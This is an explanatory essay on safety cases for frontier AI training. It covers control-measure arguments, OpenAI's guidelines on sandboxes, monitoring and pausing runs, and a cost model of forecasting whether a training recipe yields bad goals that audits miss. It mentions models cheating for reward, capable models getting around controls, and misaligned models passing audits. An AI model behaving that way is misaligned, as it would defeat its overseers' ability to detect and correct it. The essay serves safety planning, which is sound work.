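Other industries have long had to justify dangerous projects without perfect forecasts. One of their tools is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to decisions about training an AI as well as deploying it. It describes four kinds of argument, which require different knowledge when the model doesn't exist yet.

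| Argument | What a developer would have to know before training |
|---|---|
| The model is unable to cause a catastrophe | An upper limit on its abilities |
| Control measures would stop it | An upper limit on its abilities, and how strong the controls are |
| It could cause a catastrophe but won't | Its goals, or how it behaves in untested situations |
| Credible AI advisers judge it safe | That the advisers are competent and honest |

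Only the third argument depends on a forecast of the model's own goals. The first two depend on a forecast of its abilities, which is easier, though Snell and colleagues predicted abilities only about two to four times ahead in compute. A developer can therefore make a case for a training run while assuming the worst about the model's goals. That case becomes weaker as models become more capable, because they would be better able to get around the controls.

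In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* made a similar proposal. It calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability and makes them hard to do as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. The word "continues" means that evidence from earlier in the run can count.

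According to The Indian Express, the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under them, developers should clean up the training tasks so that cheating doesn't earn reward, attack their own sandboxes using checkpoints from the run, keep records that nobody can alter, and run live monitoring that can pause the run automatically. The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, not to later use of the model. Most of these measures need no forecast of what goals the model will learn, although cleaning up the tasks relies on the simple forecast that models learn what training rewards.

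By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when alignment is less certain, and more on alignment once a model has wider access. It also says developers should train frontier models without live internet access. The company is describing its own procedures and doesn't say how often the reviews miss something.

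A later proposal would give loss forecasts a direct role in safety. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI's leaders want companies to prove they have adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set level of capability. They would set the levels partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and equals e raised to the loss. A loss of 2.14 gives a perplexity of 8.5, and an error of 0.2% in the loss changes the perplexity by about 0.4%. A developer with a forecast as accurate as Marin's would therefore know before a run roughly when the model will cross such a level.

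OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also wouldn't show what goals a model has. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants the criteria for the first level to focus on whether people can still monitor the model. The forecast would therefore determine when to do an inspection, whose results would decide whether to continue.

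### When a weak forecast is worth its price

Developers sometimes make forecasts of this kind already. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment" from smaller-scale training. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the smaller runs cost, how well they predict the large run, and how much a later audit of the large run would miss.

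Suppose a developer has two training recipes. One produces a bad goal in 20% of runs and the other in 40%, but the developer doesn't know which is which. A run costs $12 million. The developer picks a recipe, trains a model and audits it. If the model fails, the developer discards it and repeats the same recipe with a new seed until a model passes. The audit never rejects a good model, but misses a share m of the bad ones. For a recipe that gives a bad goal with probability p,

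expected number of runs = 1 / (1 − p × (1 − m))

chance that the deployed model is bad = p × m / (1 − p × (1 − m))

With a miss rate of 20%, the better recipe needs 1.19 runs on average and the worse one needs 1.47, which costs about $3.4 million more. The chance of deploying a bad model is 4.8% with the better recipe and 11.8% with the worse one.

Suppose choosing by forecast gives the better recipe 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The forecast is then worth 20% of the difference in value between the recipes. The last column assumes that deploying a bad model does $1 billion of damage.

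| Audit's miss rate | Saving on training | Fall in the chance of deploying a bad model | Total value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.0 million | None | $1.0 million |
| 5% | $0.9 million | 0.4 points | $4.9 million |
| 20% | $0.7 million | 1.4 points | $14.7 million |
| 50% | $0.3 million | 2.8 points | $28.1 million |

If the audit is perfect, a forecast only saves the developer from training models it would later discard. As the audit gets worse, the developer discards fewer models, so this saving shrinks, but the forecast becomes much more valuable because it prevents bad models that the audit would miss.

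Such a forecast might cost very little. If pilots developed bad goals as often as full runs, three pilots of each recipe would identify the better one about 70% of the time. Six pilots at a thousandth of the full run's compute would cost $72,000. At a miss rate of 20%, the saving on training alone would cover that cost if the pilots identified the better recipe just over 52% of the time. If the pilots had to be ten times as large for the bad goals to appear, they would cost $720,000, slightly more than the saving on training, so the developer would run them only to prevent damage.

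The forecast is worth more if a bad model can do harm before its audit. At a miss rate of 20%, the developer would start an average of 0.24 bad runs with the better recipe and 0.59 with the worse one. The forecast prevents 20% of the difference, or 0.07 bad runs. If each bad run did $100 million of damage during training, this would add $7 million to the forecast's value, because an audit of the finished model could not prevent that damage.

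The weakest assumption behind all these figures is that the developer can recognise a bad goal in a pilot. If the audit misses some bad goals, the pilots compare the recipes only on the goals it can find. A recipe that produced fewer detectable bad goals but more undetectable ones would then wrongly appear to be the better one. To guard against this, the developer would need a forecast that doesn't depend on the same tests, such as one based on a good reason in the data to expect one goal rather than another.
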